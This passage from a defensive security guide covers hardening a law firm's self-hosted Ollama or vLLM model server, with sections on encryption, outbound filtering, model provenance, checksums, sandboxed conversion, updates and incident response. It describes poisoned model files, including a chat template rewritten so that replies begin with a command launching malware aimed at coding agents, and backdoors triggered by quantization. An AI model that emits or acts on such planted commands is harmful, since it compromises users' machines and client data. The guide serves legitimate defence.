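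A proxy that allows only certain endpoints doesn't make those endpoints safe. Attackers can still exploit flaws in how the server handles ordinary chat requests, or send valid requests with harmful settings. By default, vLLM lets one request ask for up to 16,384 separate answers to a single prompt. The vLLM guide suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers. An Ollama user can keep a model in memory indefinitely through an ordinary chat request, unless the proxy also inspects the request's contents.

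### Encryption

The simplest kind of web login sends the password in a form that anyone who intercepts it can read, so the firm has to turn on encryption together with the login, even though encryption alone would stop fewer attacks than the login. The Nginx example in Ollama's FAQ uses port 80, the port for unencrypted web traffic, so the firm has to change that setting too. The NSA recommends the latest version of TLS, the protocol HTTPS uses for encryption.

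TLS protects prompts, answers and passwords between the laptop and the proxy. If the proxy and Ollama are on separate machines, the traffic between them is still unencrypted, because Ollama can't encrypt it. Putting both on one machine avoids the problem. The NSA also recommends encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs, which helps if somebody steals the disk.

The server has to decrypt each request to answer it, so encryption does not protect against a memory leak in Ollama, a malicious model or a colleague with a valid password.

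### Outbound filtering

A local model doesn't need the internet to answer a question. Ollama connects to other machines mainly to download models and updates, so the firm can block all other outgoing connections.

Firewalls usually filter by IP address, which works poorly for registries whose addresses change. Ollama's FAQ describes a setting, HTTPS_PROXY, that sends downloads through a second proxy, which can allow registries by name. An attacker who runs code on the machine can ignore this setting, so the firewall must also block every outgoing connection that doesn't go through the proxy.

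Firewall rules that limit outbound connections to approved hosts stop a server from pulling a model from a bare IP address or sending a token to a fake login service. If the rules also cover the office network, they prevent the server from contacting internal machines on an attacker's behalf. On vLLM, the operator can also list the sites from which the server may fetch images and turn off redirects. vLLM's optional Python tool needs separate rules because it runs model-written code in a container that can normally reach the rest of the network.

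Outbound filtering would have kept Bleeding Llama's stolen data from leaving through Ollama's push function, but Ollama would still have copied the memory into a new model. A filter that checks only the destination's name can't distinguish downloads from uploads, so an attacker who can upload to a permitted registry can still send stolen data there. Outbound filtering also doesn't block data that leaves in the reply to an incoming request, as the stolen data did in Heartbleed.

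Allowing access to ollama.com for downloads may also let prompts reach Ollama's cloud models. If the firm wants only local models, it can set OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD to 1 and restart Ollama. Ollama's log then shows that the cloud features are off.

### Keeping other secrets off the server

Ollama should run as a separate service with only its own settings. If an administrator starts it from a session that contains other programs' credentials, or puts the settings for several programs in one shared file, its environment may include credentials it doesn't need, such as the password to the firm's document database or the keys to the firm's cloud storage. Open WebUI's passwords should go only to Open WebUI, and system prompts should not contain passwords.

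With these changes, a leak of Ollama's memory gives the attacker fewer ways into other systems. It still exposes the employees' prompts, which may matter more to a law firm than the keys, because the firm can't undo the disclosure of a client's secret the way it can replace a key.

None of the six protections prevents colleagues from learning about each other's prompts through response times, which requires separate caches.

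### Choosing which model files to allow

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies in seven other countries, recommends that organisations get models from reputable providers, treat everything from the web as untrusted, and keep a register of the versions they have tested and approved. At the law firm, one administrator can maintain this register as a short list. Ollama has no list of approved sources, so the proxy and the outbound filter enforce the firm's list.

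The register should identify exact versions, because a publisher can change a model after people have started to trust it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two were the files in which Düzgün found Windows malware, which nothing would normally run. On 26 November their publisher changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the malware. A copy downloaded a week earlier contained the malware but not the command.

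The command does nothing until a person or a program runs it, but the other three models were meant for coding agents that can run commands by themselves. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written for the browser's developers, assumes that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output. An operator who accepts this will sandbox an agent even if its model came from a good source.

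Official advice on model sources is less useful for choosing between well-known models. In its 2026 guide to open-source software, CISA tells US federal agencies to treat a model as having "incomplete provenance" if its training data isn't available, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Few developers of popular downloadable models publish all their training data, so nearly every model the firm might choose would need the stricter controls CISA recommends.

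### What a checksum proves

A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents. Ollama's digests are an example. If a file's checksum matches the one the publisher gave, the file almost certainly arrived unchanged. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a match doesn't rule out changes made before publication. For example, the malicious models on Hugging Face would have matched their checksums.

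A checksum from the same website as the file adds little protection, because an attacker who replaces one can replace the other. A digital signature is better, because making one requires the publisher's private key, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious file. llama.cpp's security policy tells operators to compare downloads with a known good value, but also says no reliable method exists for detecting malicious models.

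Checksums are most useful after the firm has approved a model. The administrator can record the digest of the model's manifest, which covers the template as well as the weights, and store it on another machine. A later mismatch shows that somebody has changed the model, for example by rewriting its template through create.

Converting a model changes its checksum, so the firm has to record a new one and test the converted file. The Australian guidance suggests compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware or poisoning. Compression calls for caution, though, because in Egashira and colleagues' attack, converting the model to a smaller format triggers the bad behaviour.

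### Loading and converting files separately

The NSA advises operators to inspect a new model in a separate, secure zone before running it in the company's normal environment. The company could use a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine should contain no client data or keys, and it should run the converter under an account with few privileges.

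The administrator copies the model file in and disconnects the network. The converter then reads the file and writes the version the firm wants. The administrator compares the template with the original developer's, asks the converted model some test questions and records its checksum. The file goes to the shared server only after these steps.

Converting a model file on a disposable machine with no network connection limits the damage a malicious file can do. If the file exploits a missing length check during conversion, as in Bleeding Llama, the memory it can copy contains no users' conversations and can't be sent out. If the file takes control of the converter, the attacker controls a machine the administrator can delete. A container uses fewer resources but offers less separation because it shares the host's operating system. At Pwn2Own 2026, two teams successfully attacked the NVIDIA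 toolkit that gives containers access to graphics cards.

Chromium's guidelines recommend parsing complex input in a sandboxed process that passes on a simpler, safe format. A model converter can do something similar, because it calculates new sizes and offsets for the file it writes, replacing any contradictory ones in the original. This protection fails if the original file takes over the converter, which could then write anything. Templates and hidden behaviour in the weights may also survive a conversion.

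The firm should limit which files the shared server can change. The standard Linux installer gives Ollama a separate account, called ollama, which needs write access to the model folder but not to the program's files. Ollama's usual Docker image runs as root, so the firm should choose a different user for the container and make the program folder read-only. These two changes would have blocked the attack in CVE-2026-103663, which depended on writing to the program folder.

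### Fuzzing and memory-safe languages

Operators can limit the harm from errors in the code that reads model files, but only developers can remove them. Fuzzing finds errors triggered by simple damage to a file, but it rarely produces files whose fields contradict each other, so developers also need to write such files deliberately. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes can also miss a leak like Bleeding Llama, because the server keeps running. A memory checker catches such leaks by stopping the program at the first read outside a block of memory, but only for inputs the fuzzer tries.

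Memory-safe languages such as Go and Rust check whether a memory access is valid, either before the program runs or at the moment of access, so a bad length normally causes an error or a crash instead of a leak. An attacker may still be able to make the server unavailable, but that is much less serious than stolen prompts.

Memory-safe languages don't protect code where programmers turn the checks off, as with the unsafe.Slice function that CERT/CC blames for Ollama's leak, or code in the C and C++ libraries a program calls. Rewriting only Ollama's outer layer in a safer language would not change the llama.cpp code that Tokarev and Itach audited.

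A model server written entirely in Rust could still save a file in the wrong folder, run a malicious template or delete a model for an anonymous caller, because none of these requires a memory error.

### Updates

On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads new versions automatically and prompts the user to restart. On Linux, which the firm's shared server runs, an administrator has to run the installer again, so the computers that most need updates may not get them automatically.

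CISA tells agencies to install security patches as soon as practical, keep an inventory of the open-source components they use, and replace software whose security problems remain unresolved, according to Help Net Security. A firm's inventory needs to list both each product and the engine inside it. For example, a container image that includes Open WebUI and Ollama needs to be replaced when Ollama releases a fix.

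Ollama's developers released the fix for Bleeding Llama nine weeks before its CVE record appeared, so the firm can't rely on security labels to decide which updates matter. It should install every stable release within days, after a short test on the virtual machine. Version 0.17.1 stops the memory leak, but the firm needs at least 0.35.0 to fix CVE-2026-103663 as well.

New versions often add limits that operators couldn't easily add themselves. For example, vLLM now limits the decoded size of an audio file to 256 MiB. Before that, a 25 MB file could expand to about 14.9 GB. Updates can also break things, so operators should keep the previous version in case they need to roll back quickly, but they shouldn't run a vulnerable version for long.

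### After an exposure

If an administrator discovers that the router has been forwarding Ollama's port for months, the first step is to disconnect the server without deleting anything. Cornelißen recommends saving the model list, the logs and, if possible, a copy of the disk, because deleting a suspicious model also deletes evidence.

Next, the administrator compares the server's model list with the models the staff installed. Names that contain an IP address, the domain of a tunneling service or words such as "beacon" and "probe" are suspicious, and nobody should run those models or open the addresses in their names. An intruder can delete entries, so a list with no unexpected models is only weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

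The server's logs may show signs of an attack or misuse. A create request followed by a push to an unknown address would fit the Bleeding Llama attack, while many chat requests at night suggest that somebody was using the model for free. If the requests came through a proxy, its log is more useful than Ollama's, which may show only the proxy's address. The firewall's records can show whether large amounts of data left the network. If logs are missing, an attack may still have happened.

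The firm should use a clean computer to replace every password and key that was in Ollama's environment or in files Ollama could read. It should replace keys to client data on the first day, although Cyera's advice on the memory leak lists this work among the tasks for the first week. If the server was signed in to ollama.com, the administrator should also revoke the server's key there and look for unfamiliar use.

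If the administrator finds an entry that nobody can explain, Rapid7 advises treating the whole machine as compromised, according to Cornelißen. The firm should reinstall the server rather than just delete the unexplained model, review the old configuration before reusing it, and check connected systems such as the document database. If prompts with personal data may have leaked, the firm must tell its data protection officer at once. Under EU law, an organisation that must report a breach generally has 72 hours to do so after learning of it.

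### Which protection works against which attack

The table applies to the law firm's Ollama server. The last column gives any official advice on each attack from the guides mentioned above.

| Attack | Most effective protection | What also helps | Official guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on the internet uses or changes models | Listening only where needed | Login | NSA: firewalls that admit only listed traffic |
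| A guest or hijacked device in the office calls the API | Login | Blocking administrative endpoints | NSA: login and authorisation for APIs |
| A web page reaches the server through DNS rebinding | Login at the proxy, or a working Host check | Encryption | None specific |
| An infected laptop deletes, rewrites or steals a model | Blocking administrative endpoints | Outbound filtering, against theft only | NSA: separate users from administrators |
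| Someone intercepts traffic in the office | Encryption | Proxy and Ollama on one machine | NSA: latest version of TLS |
| An uploaded file copies the server's memory | Updates | Blocking create; outbound filtering, against removal only; fewer secrets in the environment | CERT/CC: restrict or disable uploads |
| An administrator loads a file that attacks the loader | Updates, and opening the file first on a separate machine | Approved sources; few privileges | NSA: inspect models in a secure zone |
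| A template or weights contain hidden behaviour | Approved sources; no complete protection | Comparing templates; testing the converted model | Australian Cyber Security Centre: test at first use and regularly afterwards |
| A valid user exploits a flaw in chat requests | Updates | Few privileges; limits on requests | CISA, in Help Net Security: patch as soon as practical |
| A colleague infers prompts from response times | Separate caches | Limits on the number of requests | None specific |
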